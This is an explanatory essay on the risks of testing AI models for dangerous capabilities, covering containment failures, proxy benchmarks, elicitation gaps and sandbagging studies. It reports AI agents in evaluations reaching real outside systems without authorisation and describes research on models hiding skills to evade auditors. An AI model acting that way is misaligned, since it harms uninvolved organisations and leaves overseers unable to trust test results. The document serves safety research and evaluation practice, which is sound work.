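# When measuring a dangerous capability creates the danger being measured

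## Why testing for a dangerous capability can cause harm

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would cause serious harm if somebody misused it, such as breaking into computer networks, helping a novice develop a biological weapon or manipulating people on a large scale. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Specialist firms that work with the companies also run them, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, companies and governments rely partly on these results to make highly consequential decisions about releasing models.

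Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a developer tests a model before release because it does not yet know what the model can do. The same ignorance makes the test hard to contain, because whoever builds the closed network has to guess the model's capabilities from those of earlier models. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, contrasts testing with ordinary use, when a system's controls draw on evidence from earlier tests. During a test that follows a new round of training, that evidence does not exist yet, so the controls may be too weak for what the model can now do.

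The extent of this ignorance is disputed. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argued that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to expect that AI could carry out such an attack. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a case of its own that July, admits that the institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Some of the apparent ignorance was therefore a failure to update what people already knew.

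### What testers try to bring out, and what they switch off

A model does not show everything it can do when first asked. Elicitation is the effort to get it to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, more computation or further training. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early account of how this kind of testing should work, gives an example of why this effort matters. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that it performed significantly better when they got it to reason step by step. Nobody had changed the model, so anyone who tested it during those months on problems that call for such reasoning would have underestimated its capability.

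Testing can therefore prove that a capability is present much more easily than that it is absent. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

Fidelity, or how closely a test matches the conditions under which people would use the capability in the real world, matters as much as elicitation. A written quiz on network security has low fidelity, while a simulated company network with passwords, staff documents and an internet connection has much higher fidelity. Real attackers can go online and download tools, so a model tested without internet access or downloaded tools may do worse than it would if an attacker used it. AISI gave its test agents open internet access because it wanted to reproduce what a capable human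 attacker could do.

Testers also reduce the model's safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit misuse after release. There is a strong case for doing this. When a model refuses a request, the tester learns almost nothing about whether it could have helped, and someone who later gets past the refusal can use whatever ability the model has. Measuring a model before its safeguards are added is called *pre-mitigation* testing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defends it as preparation for the worst case, worth doing even if attackers are extremely unlikely to get past the safeguards. Anthropic adds that a developer needs to understand a capability in some detail before it can design the right safeguards for it.

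Critics of capability testing reply that even these results may greatly understate what a model can do, because an untried prompt or tool could draw out more. The 2025 paper accepts this and treats every result as a lower bound, with a safety margin above it. This is sensible, but it leaves open how wide the margin should be.

When the safeguards are off, containment protects everyone else. It consists of the measures that keep a test's actions, outputs and models from affecting anyone outside the test. Anthropic says that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the containment is adequate. It also says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour that led to its 2026 incidents. If that is right, the models were more dangerous to other people during the safety test than they would have been after release.

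### Four ways a test can hurt someone

Testing causes harm most directly when the system under test acts on the world outside the test. Unlike ordinary software, an AI agent, a model that plans and takes actions through software tools, changes its strategy during a test to get a better score. When one attempt fails, it plans again, tries another tool or looks somewhere else. Lu points out that testers often set an agent a goal and leave the method open, which creates strong pressure to find some path that works. If the intended path is blocked, the agent may use a machine on the real internet instead. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations while working on capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles that a player solves by breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden piece of text.

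Realistic test environments make this kind of accident more likely. Practice networks commonly contain realistic details, so a model can't reliably tell that a target is real because it looks real. Official guidance has begun to treat testing as a source of harm to outsiders. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, covers incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and breach their operator's limits. It lists evaluation as one of the stages at which this can happen and says that the effects may reach an external party.

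Testers can also make a more dangerous model in order to test it. The mildest step is switching off an external filter, which leaves the model unchanged and can be reversed. In some tests, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack the model's own safety training. A research team may also go further and deliberately train a model to be good at something harmful, to find out how far a determined misuser could get. For this kind of training, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* distinguishes between following an off-the-shelf method and doing work original enough to count as a research contribution. Such original work is arguably comparable to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities to study them, and it may call for very high security and a demanding risk assessment before anyone starts. The trained model still exists after the test, and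 an insider can leak it or an intruder can steal it.

Testing can also harm the people who take part. To measure whether a model can deceive people, a tester needs someone for it to try to deceive. When the Alignment Research Center tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its wider release, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. Google DeepMind built a game in which a model has to steer an unaware human partner into saying a particular word. Neither example is grave, and the ordinary harm that *Model evaluation for extreme risks* describes is emotional distress among crowdworkers. Still, it is hard to get participants' informed consent without spoiling the measurement, because a person who knows exactly what the model is attempting is no longer a fair test of whether the attempt works.

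The remaining danger is that a test can leave behind hazardous outputs or knowledge. A weapons programme can learn from a published result that something is possible, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* repeats the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built. Others can train their models on test questions about a dangerous subject. Elicitation techniques that took experts months to find would save a misuser months of work, and Song and colleagues likewise warn that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. An uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, could leave its participants with hazardous knowledge. In all these cases, better tests tend to create greater hazards.

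### A drug-design model run in reverse

The best-known precedent comes from chemistry. In 2021 the organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference series for scientists and arms-control experts, invited the North Carolina drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. "The thought had never previously struck us," the company's researchers wrote afterwards. To answer the question, they took a model they had built to design medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it.

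In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins reported that their software had generated 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new structures that the software predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* omits the details of its approach, which only its reviewers could see. Ekins describes the rest of the filtering in slides from a later talk with the same title. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, reviewed and approved the text before the authors submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers then cut more details from the manuscript, which the authors had already censored themselves. Publication took five months.

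The list was probably less dangerous than the headlines suggested. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a summary from Lentzos's university, King's College London, called the molecules "highly toxic" but confirms that nobody made any of them, so their toxicity was a prediction. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, the study showed how easily someone could redirect a tool for making medicines, but not whether any particular structure would poison anyone. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) adds that an attacker would still find the traditional agents easier to use than new ones. Brackmann and most of the co-authors work at Spiez Laboratory, so they had good reason to take the matter seriously.

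The researchers tested whether their model could produce a list of potential weapons by having it produce one, so the test result was itself the hazard. They could not know how bad the list would be until it was on their own server. The work drew attention from the White House and a telephone call from the FBI, which Ekins counts as a gain for awareness of dual use (the potential of the same work to serve good and harmful ends). But in the same slides he asks whether the work should have been published at all, and recommends weighing benefit against risk before such work begins.

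### Missing a capability and losing control of a test

If a test misses a dangerous capability, the developer releases the model with weaker safeguards than it needs, under what *Model evaluation for extreme risks* calls "a false sense of security". Any harm comes later, because somebody first has to discover the capability, want to misuse it and succeed. In the meantime, the developer can keep testing the model and monitoring how people use it, and can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model if the original result was wrong. This works when the model runs on the developer's own computers, but mostly fails when anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the developer cannot recall the copies.

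If containment fails during a test, the system can cause harm immediately, without a criminal to misuse it. It is already acting without its safeguards, and in a cyber test it is pursuing an attack that the testers assigned. Lu notes that once an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information out, shutting it down cannot necessarily undo the effect. The harm can fall on organisations that had no part in training, evaluating or hosting the model.

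Neither the victims of a misused product nor the people harmed by an escaped test agreed to the risk. But the testers are more directly responsible for the escaped test, because their own experiment caused the harm, while the misused product harmed people only after a criminal misused it. Missing a dangerous capability may well be the larger error, since a release can expose far more people than a single test run. Which error does more harm overall also depends on how likely each one is. A stolen test model or a leaked dataset shares features of both cases, because someone must still misuse it to cause harm, but the testers caused the exposure and cannot reverse it.

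Reducing one of the two errors can also make the other more likely. Internet access, disabled filters and harder elicitation all make underestimation less likely, but they also require stronger containment. It is less clear how severe this trade-off has to be. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (March 2026) concedes that a fully realistic assessment with no precautions could cause the risks it should help prevent. But it argues that test environments could become much more realistic without becoming significantly more dangerous, for instance by giving agents goals that are unlikely to lead to harm, or by using settings where harm is difficult to cause, such as capture-the-flag exercises. Four months later, Anthropic reported its three break-ins, all of them from capture-the-flag exercises. The paper's argument still holds in principle, because it assumed that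 containment would work. In Anthropic's case, the exercise was supposed to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner had left the connection open.

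## What harmless stand-in tasks can show

Testers can avoid many of these accidents by using a proxy task, a harmless task that they choose because they expect success on it to predict success on a harmful one. For example, a model may answer questions about laboratory technique instead of planning a weapon, or solve a capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking exercise instead of attacking a company. Written questions don't put anyone's network at risk, and testers can easily give the same few hundred questions to a dozen models.

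In return, the tester has to infer a model's ability on the harmful task from its score on the harmless one. That inference is sound only if the tester knows how closely performance on the two tasks is correlated. Imagine 100 models, 50 of which could really help someone carry out an attack. Suppose 48 of those 50 pass a proxy test, but so do 40 of the other 50. The test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a capability that is present, is high, at 96%. A failure is therefore somewhat reassuring, since only 2 of the 12 models that fail are dangerous. But a pass adds very little information, because 55% of the models that pass (48 of 88) are dangerous, and the tester could have assumed 50% without running the test.

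Nobody knows these numbers for a real test, because working them out would require already knowing which models can help with an attack. Testers therefore argue for the link from what they know about how attacks work. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe how to build that argument in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*. A tester starts from the decision that the result will inform, works out who might attack what, and picks a capability that would make a critical difference to the attacker, such as one that removes a bottleneck. The tester also decides in advance what level of that capability counts as dangerous, to avoid arguments about it once the results are in.

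Their example shows how easily a stand-in task can fail to measure the intended capability. Suppose a tester hides a flaw in some code and asks a model to find and exploit it, to measure whether the model can discover new flaws. If the same exercise was in the training data, the model may just remember the solution. If it wasn't, a model with internet access may look the flaw up. Cutting off internet access prevents that but makes the test less realistic.

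A proxy can overstate the danger when it measures knowledge but the harmful task also requires practical skill, so some researchers check the written biology tests with laboratory trials. Beginners can fail even at planning when they have a knowledgeable model to help them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two models that beat human experts on written virology questions, and a small trial in which 17 of 20 novices using one of the two models scored zero on a laboratory plan.

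A proxy can also understate the danger when the test leaves out tools, time or repeated attempts that an attacker would have. In an earlier study at RAND, an American research institute, people with AI assistance struggled with a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking exercises and almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same exercises to AI agents, which solved each of them in under an hour. The agents also ran on newer models, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the change in set-up. Even so, treating the earlier result as a limit on what AI could contribute would have been badly wrong within about a year.

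### WMDP and its discarded questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) was an early public attempt to measure hazardous knowledge with questions that were safe to publish. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) spent more than $200,000 on its 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which they describe in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard, from textbook facts to directly usable instructions, and drew the questions from the middle level. Each question covers knowledge that an attacker would need before the hazardous part, that is closely related to it, or that is one component of it.

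Some of the draft questions were themselves too sensitive. Specialists flagged any question that worried them, and the team dropped it at once. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists checked every question in those fields. Outside lawyers then helped the team assess the whole set against US export controls.

Li and colleagues kept 122 of the discarded biology questions private and used them to test the proxy. If the harmless questions were a good stand-in, a model should score about as well on the private set as on the public one. They tested two models before and after *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. The scores on the two sets were similar each time, and the team concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

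That conclusion is fair but narrow. It rests on two models in two conditions each, and it connects two sets of multiple-choice questions with each other, not with the ability to help somebody make a weapon. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the necessary sequence of steps. High scores were also common from the start. Zephyr-7B, a small model that anyone could download, answered 65.5% of the biology questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

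### Virology questions that models answer better than experts

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to practice. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Its questions cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, which virologists usually learn at the bench, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Human experts averaged 22.1%.

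The scoring explains why that figure is so low for experts. In the format Reflection AI used, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. If errors are independent, an expert who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a six-statement question entirely right only 26% of the time. Someone who judges 90% of the statements correctly would do so 53% of the time. A model that doubles the expert score may therefore be making about half as many errors per statement, which is impressive but a smaller advantage than it appears from the headline numbers.

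Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports scores of 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5. Before Anthropic's recent update to the software that runs the test, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, so the order of those two models reversed with the update. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, and the reversal supports that view.

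In November 2026, Reflection AI published results for 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), including its own, Beam. It tested them on the text-only questions from a newer edition of VCT and on three other SecureBio tests. The expert figures below are at or above a typical expert's score.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
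| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (general laboratory knowledge) | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology (written answers to research problems) | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (work with pathogens of concern) | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |

On the 100-question pathogen test, all 13 models beat the expert reference, and the top five were within one percentage point, or one question, of each other. On VCT, which has 107 questions, the top six models were within about six points of each other. Chance in which questions were included could shift a VCT score by about five points in either direction, although this matters less when every model answers the same ones. World-Class Biology, which requires written answers, still shows a ten-point gap between Beam and the leader.

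Anthropic has a different complaint about another SecureBio test, which measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past suppliers' checks on orders. The company doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically, so it plans to drop the test. The automatic grading may reject valid approaches and accept others that would never produce a functional virus, so a score could overstate or understate a model's capability.

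### Security puzzles and the speed of saturation

CTF exercises have an advantage over written questions because the model has to act, and it either retrieves the hidden text or does not. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 exercises from four professional-level competitions and measured their difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, which ranged from 2 minutes to nearly 25 hours. The best models of 2024 solved only exercises that had taken those teams 11 minutes or less. Because the models failed so many, Zhang and colleagues split each exercise into smaller steps to get some information from the failures.

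Cybench was meant to "remain relevant for years to come", but it lasted less than two years. According to AI World, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every puzzle with up to 30 tries, and Claude Mythos Preview then solved them all on the first attempt. Anthropic called the test "no longer useful for tracking capability progression", and its September system card does not report a Cybench score. Testers call this *saturation*, meaning that strong models score so highly, or so similarly, that the results no longer distinguish them.

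Part of the rise could reflect memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions to keep the answers out of the models' training data, and nearly half of the puzzles appeared after the training cutoffs of most of the models they tested. But they also published the puzzles with working solutions, and developers may have trained later models on them, so a perfect score is weaker evidence now than it would have been in 2024. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a CTF puzzle usually demonstrates one skill, whereas a real intrusion may require an attacker to chain several discoveries together.

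Newer public tests have become saturated just as fast. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that this has now happened to another widely used test, in which an agent has to trigger flaws in real software. The security company adds that a test can be saturated at scores well below 100%, because some of the remaining failures do not reflect a lack of ability. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, a founder of the security firm Armadin, calls public cyber benchmarks "useless". Armadin's agents passed all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells its own testing, so it benefits if customers agree, but Stanford's AI Index also warned that tests designed to last for years were saturating in months.

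Some harder tests still separate models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four such tests, all about finding or exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests. The gap between successive top models is smaller. In June, Anthropic had found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills like exploit development, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview.

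Saturation also makes forecasts less reliable. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. By February 2026, it had found that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. AISI's estimates for those two models are very uncertain because it had no tasks hard enough to show their limits. Test-makers can add harder tasks, including simulations of whole company networks, but these tend to look more like real attacks, which makes it less certain that the test is harmless.

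### What secrecy about the questions costs

Biology test-makers have a related problem, because a question can be hazardous even if no model ever answers it. The simplest solution is to withhold the most dangerous questions, as Li and colleagues did, which also keeps them out of training data. But the evidence that WMDP works as a proxy now depends on 122 questions that outsiders cannot see, so they cannot check whether those questions were more dangerous than the public ones.

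Researchers can also publish everything except the sensitive text. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models. They released their software and the scores for each item, but put the hazardous prompts and the models' answers under controlled access. Outsiders can recheck the arithmetic, but they need permission to judge whether an answer deserved its score. Test-makers sometimes have to leave parts out of the marking scheme as well. For Reflection AI's planning trial, the experts omitted several key indicators from the rubric so that nobody could use it as a guide. That was prudent, but it means a plan lacking those indicators could still earn a high mark.

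Secrecy on both sides can prevent a test from happening. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent evaluators withheld their private questions from Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps users' prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. In every test that did run, Anthropic's filters blocked some prompts or sent them to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. The company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who did not check the log could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

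### How to read a reported score

Readers who cannot see a test's questions have to rely on the developer's description of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, drawn up after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test can meet it in full.

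Under the standard, a developer explains which threat the test relates to and which results would rule the capability in or out. The report gives the number and type of questions, an example, and the grading method. It identifies the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how the testers got the best performance from it. It gives averages with their uncertainty, and describes the human experts and how their test differed from the model's. The developer also connects the results to a conclusion, states what evidence would overturn it, and mentions any notable disagreement about the interpretation. If some details are too hazardous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which contributes a statement to the report. Readers still have to trust that statement, but it comes from a body that did not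 build the model.

These details can change what a score means. Reflection AI counted refusals on VCT as wrong answers and did not report them separately, so a model that refused to answer could get the same score as one that answered incorrectly. Anthropic found that refusals were lowering its results on this group of tests, and took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version instead. The two companies' VCT figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different questions put to models with different safeguards. Formatting can also affect scores. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the software treated those answers as missing until Reflection AI corrected for it.

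The grader matters just as much. Jin and colleagues compared an AI judge with three human specialists on how well models resisted pressure to misbehave and how harmful their answers were. The judge ranked responses in broadly the same order as the specialists but scored them 23.8 and 18.4 points higher, respectively, on a 100-point scale. For World-Class Biology, Reflection AI used a jury of three models, and versions of all three were also among the 13 under test, so each helped to mark its own answers. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI judges favoured their own output, though majority voting limits the effect of any such bias.

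### What a low or a high score licenses

A low score is reassuring when the proxy measures something an attacker needs and the tester gave the model a fair chance to show it. Li and colleagues claim only that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. They also checked whether their models held knowledge they didn't express. After unlearning, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could recover the right answers only slightly more often than by guessing. But unlearning did not stop people from teaching the knowledge back to a model whose weights they could download, and a user can often supply missing facts from a document or a web search. A low score therefore justifies lighter precautions only for the version tested, with the tools it had, and for the route to harm that the questions cover.

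A high score removes one reason to think the model is safe. It does not show how often the model would refuse, or how harmful its answers would be if it complied. Across 12 models, Jin and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations (0.33 to 0.56) between hazardous knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of a model's outputs. A high score still gives a developer good reason to run a more direct test, or to add precautions without waiting for one.

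Anthropic and Reflection AI drew different conclusions from models that both beat the experts at virology. Anthropic treats the expert average on VCT as its mark of notable capability. Together with other biology results, the score led it to judge that Mythos 5.1 may be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, and it applies safeguards on that assumption. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because Beam adds little to what comparable open-weight models already offer. Anthropic assessed how dangerous its model might be, while Reflection AI assessed how much difference one more release would make. Reflection AI's approach is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer of open-weight models measures itself against the others, their models can all become more dangerous without any single release counting as the one that raised the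 risk.

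## Experiments on how much a cautious test misses

Several groups have measured how much a model's score depends on the tester's effort. They test a model on the same tasks twice, first with modest effort and then with more computation, better tools or further training. The difference between the two results is the *elicitation gap*. In published experiments, this gap ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to a sevenfold difference in the length of task a model can finish.

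When a cautious test misses some of a model's capability, the method that reveals the rest matters as well as the amount missed. A larger computing budget mostly costs money, while further training can create a new hazard.

### Larger computing budgets

Most tests of AI agents stop after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The cap keeps tests affordable, and it used to make little difference because many models lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake, however long they ran. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was changing. AISI and the security company Irregular had each tested older and newer models on private hacking exercises with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI. The newer models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget.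 On about 8% of AISI's tasks, no attempt succeeded until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens helps about as much as going from 2.5 to 5 million, at ten times the extra cost. A single attempt was still cheap, averaging about $10 at AISI's limit and never reaching $60. Testing gets expensive because testers repeat many tasks many times to get a reliable rate. An attacker who needs only one success can skip most of those runs, so using a capability that the test missed may cost less than measuring it.

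The gap also appears in longer simulated attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the gap in human working time. The 4.7-month doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the estimated length for the strongest models rises from about 2 hours to about 14, an increase that would take about 13 months at the 4.7-month rate. The larger token budget also makes the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

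An agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a real intrusion is likely to be long.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked whether the same thing happens outside cybersecurity. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five well-known tests and compared scores at the upper end of the usual budget with scores at a larger budget.

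| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

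The size of the gap depends partly on how small the original budget was. Testers already run the two software tests with generous budgets, so raising them further added less. But HealthBench had the smallest budget and gained almost nothing, so extra computation does not help everywhere. AISI suggests that it helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. That fits the hacking exercises, where all ten models AISI tested were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens. The mathematics result is less reliable than it looks, because the team used only 12 problems and the 11.7-point gap amounts to between one and two of them.

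Some of these gains may also overstate how well a model would do in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit many answers and counted the attempt as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs on the five tests, and in all of the hacking runs, the model also received feedback on whether it had succeeded. This setup is reasonable for hacking, since an intruder usually knows whether they have got in, but less so for a medical question, where the user may be unable to tell which answer is right. When the team counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests.

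### Models built to hide a skill

Nobody knows the true limit of an ordinary model's ability, so a tester can only compare one imperfect score with another. Researchers have got around this by building models whose limit they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only when the request contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They measured the full skill with the password and then tried to recover it without the password.

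The tasks were harmless, such as programming and mathematics. Further training on a few good examples often recovered nearly all of the hidden skill. Poor examples recovered less, however many the team used. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, training by trial and error still often worked. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that these methods may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would write the examples. The experiment provides the least evidence about that situation, although it is where testers most need the methods to work.

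In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several techniques on models of the same kind. Jang, Falck and colleagues report in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that further training was generally the most effective. Their own specially built models resisted one form of training but quickly regained the skill under another.

The researchers in these experiments knew from the start that a skill was missing, but a real tester would first have to suspect it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at AISI built around this problem. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which scored at least ten percentage points below their true ability on at least one test. The other three did not sandbag, but some had odd behaviours meant to attract suspicion. A second team of three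 or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two hiding a skill. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than random guessing would do on average.

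Training was much better at recovering a hidden skill than at proving that a model had hidden one. A single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less in a dangerous capability evaluation, where the tester wants the highest genuine score whatever the reason for the lower one. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, since a model that hides one ability may be deceptive in other ways. It also notes that the training may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where a perfect answer is hard to demonstrate.

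The contest involved only one team of detectives and ten models, including those in a practice round, which is too few to estimate a general detection rate. The first team also trained its models directly to hide their abilities, as a dishonest developer might. A model that had to decide for itself when to underperform could be easier to catch, because its reasoning might reveal what it was doing.

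AISI staff searched the institute's past test runs and found no evidence of sandbagging, although *White Box Control at UK AISI* mentions some cases in which models recognised a test or gave "soft refusals". But the staff looked for overt signs, and sandbagging in the contest left almost no such signs in the transcripts. The search therefore makes crude sandbagging unlikely in those runs, but it is much weaker evidence against careful sandbagging.

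Outside testers often lack the access they need to train a model further. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that many can only send requests and read the answers, and have only days to do so. AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deeper access would help outsiders find capabilities they now miss. It would also let more people handle models without safeguards, and a dishonest tester could misuse one or leak what they learned about getting past its defences. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with controls other industries already use, such as restricted accounts and logs of each tester's activity.

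### OpenAI's worst-case version of its own model

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might. Testing the model only as released would have missed an obvious danger, because anyone who bought computing time could retrain it to stop refusing and to become better at something harmful. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes internal versions that OpenAI made as capable as it could in biology and hacking. The assumed adversary had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but lacked the means to build a similar model from scratch.

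OpenAI wanted to know whether such an adversary could bring the model to "High", and whether the result would be more dangerous than the models people could already download. High is the level in OpenAI's safety framework at which it expects a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared the altered versions with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below High, and with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

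In biology, the altered model scored far higher than the released one on some tests. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every time, while the altered version beat the human experts. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web, which suggests that much of the ability was already there. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests and about the same as o3 on a set from SecureBio. It was slightly ahead of the other open-weight models overall.

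The extra effort made hardly any difference in hacking. The specially trained version did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but within the margin of error, and it remained behind o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Within months, AISI and Irregular found large gains from longer runs with newer models, so the elicitation that was enough for gpt-oss would not have been enough for its successors.

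OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field. The company released gpt-oss but not the altered versions, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms. The researchers described their training only in outline, which they judged would be of little use to an attacker.

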